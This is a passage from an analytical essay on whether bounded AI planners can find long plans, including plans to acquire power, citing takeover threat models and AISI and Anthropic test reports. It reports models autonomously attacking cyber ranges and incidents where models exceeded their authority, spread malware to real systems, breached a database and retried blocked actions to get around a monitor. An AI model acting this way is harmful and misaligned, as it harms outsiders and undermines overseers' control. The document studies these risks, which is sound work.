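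These results also depend on unproved assumptions, mainly that P does not equal NP, which means that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but cannot be found quickly. Several related assumptions were disproved in 2026, including the 3SUM conjecture, which concerned how quickly a computer can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, a 2026 post by Bill Gasarch on the blog Computational Complexity, reproduces notes from two years earlier on why people believed such conjectures. For 3SUM, the main reason was that many people had looked for a faster method and failed. The case for P ≠ NP was stronger, because a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give fast methods for every problem in NP, while only 15 to 20 problems were linked to 3SUM in this way.

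P versus NP is still open. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI released in October brought it no closer to being settled. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* as a long-standing "warmup" for the real problem.

In October 2026, an OpenAI algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for n variables and some fixed c above zero. The algorithm's running time grows more slowly than that. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on the hypothesis and no longer establish their conclusions, though Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that those conclusions may still be true.

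The proofs about options and hierarchies did not assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The strongest of them assume that computers cannot solve every problem in NP in slightly more than polynomial time, and disproving that would require an algorithm for 3-SAT far faster than OpenAI's. OpenAI's algorithm also doesn't give planners a practical tool. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

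### When an abstraction pays for itself

Abel sets three requirements for a good abstraction: it should preserve nearly optimal behaviour, be cheap to learn, and reduce the time spent on planning or learning. The last two lead to a simple calculation. If learning the abstraction costs L and each later task saves S, it pays for itself after

L/S tasks

If a planner spends ten hours learning options that save six minutes per task, it recovers that time after 100 tasks. But if the options help with only one task in four, and considering them wastes a minute on each of the others, the average saving falls to 45 seconds and the planner needs 800 tasks. If they help with only one task in ten, the utility problem recurs, because considering the options wastes more time than they save, and the planner never recovers the ten hours.

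The methods in earlier sections differ widely by this measure. Korf's program could learn a macro table in about the time it took to solve one puzzle, so using the table made up for that time after very few puzzles. Jinnai and colleagues' algorithm takes more computation than the task it speeds up, and its options all lead to that task's goal, so they may be little help with other tasks.

For a very long plan, L/S can be less than one. A good hierarchy saves so much search on a 64-step plan that this plan alone would justify almost any L. The planner must still have enough computation to learn the hierarchy. A planner that can examine only a billion sequences gains nothing from a hierarchy that takes a trillion to find.

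### Who pays the cost

L need not come out of the planner's own budget, because developers can spend it during training, and every copy of the system then benefits. Suppose training a model to divide tasks well takes as much computation as the model then saves over ten million tasks. A single agent doing ten tasks a day would take about 2,700 years to save that much, but a million copies working at the same rate would do so in a day.

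People also did much of the work of finding good abstractions before anyone built the system, as they learned through many failed attempts how to audit a company or run an election campaign. A model that learns their concepts from text needs only the training on that text, which its developers would have done anyway for other reasons.

The objection that hierarchy moves the difficulty is therefore right about the total amount of work. But the search barrier is a claim about what a bounded planner can find with its own limited computation, and work that others have already done doesn't use any of that computation. The planner still has to work out any large step that nobody else has, and check that the steps it inherits apply to its own case.

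### How people choose subgoals

People often find subgoals for themselves, so their methods are evidence of what can be achieved with limited mental resources. In an experiment with 806 participants, Correa and colleagues tested their theory that people balance the length of a route against the effort of finding it. Each participant learned one of 30 eight-location networks by making trips between its locations. The locations appeared as icons arranged at random in a circle, so the distance between two icons was no clue to the route between them. During a trip, participants saw only the connections from their current location.

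Afterwards the participants answered questions about ten trips, such as which location they would set as a subgoal. Correa and colleagues compared the answers with several theories. Their own theory, combined with the iterative-deepening search that Korf analysed, predicted the answers better than two rival theories, in which people choose subgoals either to allow the shortest description of the best routes or by looking for clusters of closely connected locations.

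Betweenness predicted the answers even better. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like it as an easier substitute for the full calculation, which by brute force would take more work than solving the task. Exact betweenness also takes a lot of computation, but a planner can estimate it from a sample of routes. Picking the places one has visited most often would be even simpler, but this predicted the answers less well in an experiment that included extra short trips to separate the two explanations.

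Most of this evidence comes from what people said. When participants had taken one of several equally short routes, their route passed through the subgoal they later named 75 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent by chance. The difference is statistically significant but small. People who named subgoals more often also took shorter routes, but this may be because careful participants do both.

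Betweenness thus came close to the best options on Jinnai and colleagues' grids and predicted people's choices. That is encouraging for a planner that needs a rule that takes little computation, but a network of eight locations is much simpler than an economy, where the planner would first have to discover many of the routes.

### Whether training produces general-purpose search

If training is to do the work of finding good abstractions, it has to produce systems that can break down unfamiliar problems. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) that training will produce such systems. He defines general-purpose search as any process that takes a goal from a wide range and returns a plan for achieving it.

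In Wentworth's example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store chooses a time first because their calendar is nearly full. There are plenty of shops, so they leave that choice until later and pick one near wherever they will be. They then remember the frozen food and move the trip to the end of the day, when they can go straight home. Wentworth thinks many people instead picture search as generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones, which would be hopelessly slow.

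This method, called problem relaxation, ignores most of the constraints at first, as the heuristics of classical planners do. It suits many kinds of problem. Wentworth adds that the resulting rules of thumb depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, a person with little free time should choose a time first whether they are planning a holiday or a trip to the cinema. Stored solutions to common subproblems also depend more on the environment than on the goal. An agent can reuse both for many goals, so the total effort they save is more likely to exceed L.

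Wentworth then argues that training favours compact solutions. For a system that faces many problems, one procedure that accepts any goal takes less space than a separate procedure for each. That procedure can also call itself on subproblems, as when a search for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle begins by looking for a route to Sacramento. Thane Ruthenis, a commenter, adds that an agent in unfamiliar circumstances cannot rely on memorised answers, which increases the pressure on it to become general.

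Another commenter, Ivan Vendrov, disputed the argument from compactness. Standard training favours small numerical weights, which is not obviously the same as favouring short programs. Vendrov argued that if networks contained compact procedures, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but they had managed a factor of about two before performance collapsed. Lucius Bushnaq replied that small weights and simplicity may be closely related, and that a factor of two is already a lot.

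Vendrov also doubted that transformers, the networks behind most language models, would develop a procedure that calls itself, because they pass each input through a fixed number of layers. This objection is weaker for models that reason at length before answering, since each step they write becomes input for the next. Despite these doubts, the post made Vendrov substantially more confident that training would produce search.

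Oliver Sourbut objected that the definition is too broad because it could include a formula that computes the answer directly, without weighing alternatives. This hardly matters for the search barrier, because a planner with a direct method has even less need to search. But it means that good plans are weak evidence of search inside the system. Recent models' success on planning problems with disguised names fits Wentworth's prediction, but it would also fit models that rely on a large collection of learned strategies.

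Leon Lang objects that "relax the problem" is not a clear instruction, because the planner has to know which constraints to ignore. With 20 constraints, there are about a million ways to choose which to ignore. The shopper knows from experience that time is the scarce resource, but a planner without that experience would have to find out. If Wentworth is right that the same few constraints matter for most goals in an environment, the planner would have to find them only once for each new environment.

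## Does acquiring power suit hierarchical planning?

Suppose an agent wants lasting influence over an industry or a region's politics. Its abstract plan has four steps: raise money, get access to decision-makers, win allies, and secure a position that rivals can't easily take away. With ten ways to approach each step, there are only 10,000 outlines to compare, so the search barrier hardly matters at this level.

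In Knoblock's analysis, search is linear only if the planner can refine each step without revising the outline and the steps don't interfere with one another. An agent that acts before its plan is complete must also be able to recover from mistakes and have enough experience to estimate what each step will achieve. A plan for power meets these conditions fairly well if the agent wants the kind of influence that successful companies and politicians have, but much less well if it wants control that most other people would resist.

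### Skills that ordinary work also teaches

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales counts both money and control of general-purpose technology, such as computing or energy generation, as forms of power.

Agents practise the skills for gaining power on ordinary tasks. An AI system that runs a business negotiates with suppliers, hires staff, applies for permits and persuades customers, and a plan for political influence would use the same skills. Because the system already learned them when its developers trained it to run a business, a plan for power adds almost no further learning to the break-even calculation.

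These steps are also easier to refine than their size suggests, because there are many ways to achieve each one. Suppose an agent knows ten ways to raise money, and each has a 30 per cent chance of working. If their failures are independent and the agent can try them all, the chance that at least one works is 97 per cent. The later steps depend mostly on how much money the agent has, so the amount is a good state abstraction that lets the agent plan what comes next without considering how it raised the money. The abstraction fails if the source of the money matters later, for example because a potential ally objects to one of the agent's investors.

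An agent might still do better by taking a specialised route to its goal than by acquiring general resources. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that an agent able to do many things at once could do both. Drinking water may be the most important thing people do to stay alive, but they also look after their health in other ways. This reply is weaker for a bounded planner, because it can't use the effort it spends examining plans for gaining power on the specialised route.

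### Planning to plan better

A bounded planner can begin a long plan before it knows how the plan will end. Writers on AI alignment have argued that most good plans include steps that improve later planning. They regard the things usually listed as useful for most goals, such as resources, knowledge and survival, as special cases of this. If no obvious action achieves the goal, the agent can pass the problem to someone better placed to solve it, usually its own future self. People do this on a small scale when they look up from their phones while walking through a building, because they can't plan how to grasp a door handle until they have seen it.

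This makes the first steps towards power much easier to find. The agent can choose whichever action leaves it with more money, information or time to think, without comparing complete routes.

As a preparatory step, learning better abstractions can help a planner more than buying computers. With a thousand times more computation, a flat planner with ten choices per step can look only three steps further ahead. But if it learns ten large steps that each replace ten small ones, it can look ten times as far ahead with the computation it already had.

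Proponents of this argument accept that it may be close to true by definition, because they define planning broadly enough to include following rules of thumb. One critic objected that an agent with a complete table of the best action for every situation could not improve its planning, yet would often still gain resources and stay running. No bounded planner has such a table, so this objection matters little for the search barrier. A more practical problem is that an agent that keeps improving its position never reaches its goal unless it can recognise when the position is good enough to use.

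An agent might also acquire power without planning. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider systems whose behaviour comes from many competing rules of thumb, each triggered by particular circumstances. They argue that such a system may still learn to plan internally, because planning is a flexible way to solve tasks. Even if it doesn't, training reinforces useful rules, which may include rules for acquiring resources. A trading system that has learned to build up a cash reserve whenever it can will do so without considering what the money is for, however many plans there are to search.

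Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that such systems may be less drawn to extreme forms of power-seeking. Rules of thumb also come from past situations, so they are probably least reliable in the late stages of a plan to gain power, which few agents have reached.

### Whether the steps get in one another's way

An agent that raises money by cheating its partners will find it harder to win allies. A planner could avoid such conflicts between steps by checking every combination of them, but that would require much of the search that hierarchy avoids.

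Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* that subgoals normally have a limit that prevents these conflicts. They imagine someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake, and who has run out of cocoa powder. This person doesn't care if the oven melts after the cake is done, but if it melts while they are out buying cocoa, they can't bake the cake. The subgoal of buying cocoa therefore includes an implicit condition not to make the rest of the plan harder.

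A restaurant chef who bakes the same cake has to be more careful, because they don't know what later customers will order. They should leave clean plates and counter space for the other chefs, and put the eggs where the others will look for them. Wentworth and Lorell hope that similar limits apply to most goals in the wider world. If so, an AI whose goals were all of this kind would leave resources for other people and make its actions easy to follow.

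Such limits would help a hierarchical planner the way ordered monotonicity helped ALPINE, by letting the agent fill in each step separately without damaging the others.

Readers of the essay objected that the limits protect only the plan they belong to. The other chefs work for the same restaurant, but Wentworth and Lorell accept that a chef might not mind harming a taxi driver in another city. One reader added that a chef's care for the kitchen does little to protect the cockroaches there. An agent seeking political influence would have a reason not to alienate its allies, but that reason would not stop it from harming people whose cooperation it doesn't need.

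Another reader expected strict limits to be either loose enough for an agent to get around or so tight that it could hardly act. Progress can also require making things worse for a while, as when a restaurant closes for renovation and its chefs can't work.

One suggestion was to replace fixed limits with internal prices. The agent would charge each part of its plan for the scarce resources it used and for any harm it did to the other parts. The agent could then decide each part separately, without a joint search. This is easiest for resources like floor space or machine time. A reader replied that pricing damage to the agent's reputation may be intractable, because people react in complex ways. That is a serious gap for a plan to gain power, since reputation affects the agent's access, allies and often money.

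Other readers thought the argument fails when agents are opponents. In a war, each side benefits from obstructing the other, so both have reasons to be unpredictable and to seize resources early. The argument would also fail if one agent gained such a decisive advantage that nobody else's goals could constrain it.

### When opponents respond

In the planners of Marthi, Russell and Wolfe, a large step needed only one good outcome, because the planner chose which outcome occurred. If an opponent chooses instead, every outcome has to be good enough. Suppose winning a contract can leave an agent's main rival either indifferent or determined to stop the agent. If the next step works only against an indifferent rival, the agent can't rely on the plan.

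Opposition can ruin a plan even when each step would probably succeed on its own. If a plan needs four steps, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of success, it succeeds 41 per cent of the time. If the first step alerts opponents who halve the chances of the other three, the plan succeeds only 5 per cent of the time. But if each success attracts allies, raising the chances of the later steps to 90, 95 and 98 per cent, the plan succeeds about 67 per cent of the time.

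Bacchus and Yang found that search takes the most computation when faults appear only after several rounds of refinement. An opponent's response can appear even later, after the agent has started to act. The agent can reduce this problem by planning only the next step in detail and waiting to see how others react. With five possible responses to each of three steps, there are 125 possible sequences, but the agent will face only one. But waiting is safe only if the agent can recover from a bad response.

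Recovery is often harder in a contest for power than in other work. A programmer can rerun a failed test, but a politician whom journalists catch rigging a vote can't restart the campaign. If each attempt at a step has a 10 per cent chance of success, an agent that can make 20 attempts succeeds 88 per cent of the time. If each failure also carries a 50 per cent chance that others shut the project down, the agent succeeds only about 18 per cent of the time.

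This matters most for extreme goals, because an agent that tries and fails to take control of a society may not get a second attempt, whereas a firm that loses one contract can bid for the next.

### How far past experience reaches

An agent seeking ordinary influence can learn from written accounts of a huge number of businesses, campaigns and negotiations, including failed ones, and from how often each step succeeds in its own work. But there is no example of an AI system disempowering a whole society. Histories of coups and conquests are relevant, though they describe people who took power with the help of many other people.

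Bales distinguishes three ways AI systems might disempower humans. They might exert illegitimate control over people, undermine people's ability to build flourishing lives, or leave humanity with no influence over how civilisation develops. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting them to become so powerful is speculative.

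An agent seeking almost total power could not estimate its chances from similar cases. It would also struggle to practise, since a failed rehearsal on real people might warn them. It could still combine familiar steps, and a very capable planner might reason correctly about a situation nobody has seen. But it would depend on its own predictions of how people would respond, so it would face the prediction barrier as well as the search barrier. Past experience is therefore least useful for this goal, which is also the case where Tarsney found instrumental convergence most predictive.

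### Tests on defended computer networks

Attacks on computer networks partly test these conditions, because they take many steps and defenders try to stop them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models by having them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Its first two cyber ranges required 32 steps and 7 steps. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computation a model used, with no sign of levelling off. Each doubling of computation therefore added about the same amount of progress, so the computation needed for further progress grew exponentially. Flat search would produce this pattern, but so could other things, such as later steps being harder.

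The number of steps was a poor predictor of difficulty. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It completed the shorter attack, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The target networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it. The table shows the results.

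| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had no human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. They found a workable route that nobody had prepared, despite the large number of possible routes. This is strong evidence against the search barrier in this domain.

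The test is weaker evidence of how models would fare against opponents who respond. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. The network had strong defences, but nobody changed them during an attack, so a model lost little more than time when an attempt failed.

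Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* indicates that these models may find it harder to avoid detection than to break in. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all the individual tests of simulated network attacks, compared with 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of evasion, it scored 52 per cent and the older model scored 51. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Since it later solved Zero Energy in every completed run, the two evaluations probably differed in their targets or in the time and computation they allowed.

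Outside these tests, defenders have started to respond. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that software makers issued security fixes at record rates in the months after intelligence agencies warned in June about AI-assisted attacks. As of September, there had been no comparable rise in attacks. But a British official cited in the article warned that attacks will probably grow, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

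### Whether the agents wanted power

When a model breaks into a network because its testers asked it to, that is evidence of ability but not of a motive to gain power. Incidents in which models exceeded their instructions are more relevant to motive. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

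In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 needed an online account and looked for money to pay for a service that would help it open one. When that failed, it found a free alternative. It then published malicious software, which 15 real systems installed, and used access from one of them to enter a company's database.

The model sought money and access as subgoals, as instrumental convergence predicts, and found another way when a step failed. But it did this to complete the exercise its testers had set. In all four incidents, Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. The company attributed the behaviour to recklessness and a tendency to explain away signs that the systems were real. The case also supports the readers who doubted Wentworth and Lorell's argument, since the model pursued its subgoals without an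 effective constraint against harming outsiders.

Anthropic also reran parts of this attack with a program that blocks dangerous actions. When the program blocked an action, Mythos 5 often tried similar ones, which the program also blocked. The model made only fairly simple changes to get around the program, although Anthropic ran few of these tests. For this model at least, a defence that keeps responding may be much harder to overcome than one that stays the same.

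In another experiment, Anthropic researchers tested models' willingness to carry out an attack separately from their ability. They recreated an earlier attack on the software company Hugging Face and made the necessary steps simple. None of the production models they tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that they had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38 per cent of runs. In a separate simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, the same version took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

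AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar incident in July, in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during a routine test. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI as saying that in some runs the agent did this even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. An agent can therefore exceed its authority even when the task doesn't require it.

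An agent that kept its access after finishing a task, or gathered resources the task didn't need, would be clearer evidence of a motive for power. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models kept working on the exercises except when they tried to abandon them.
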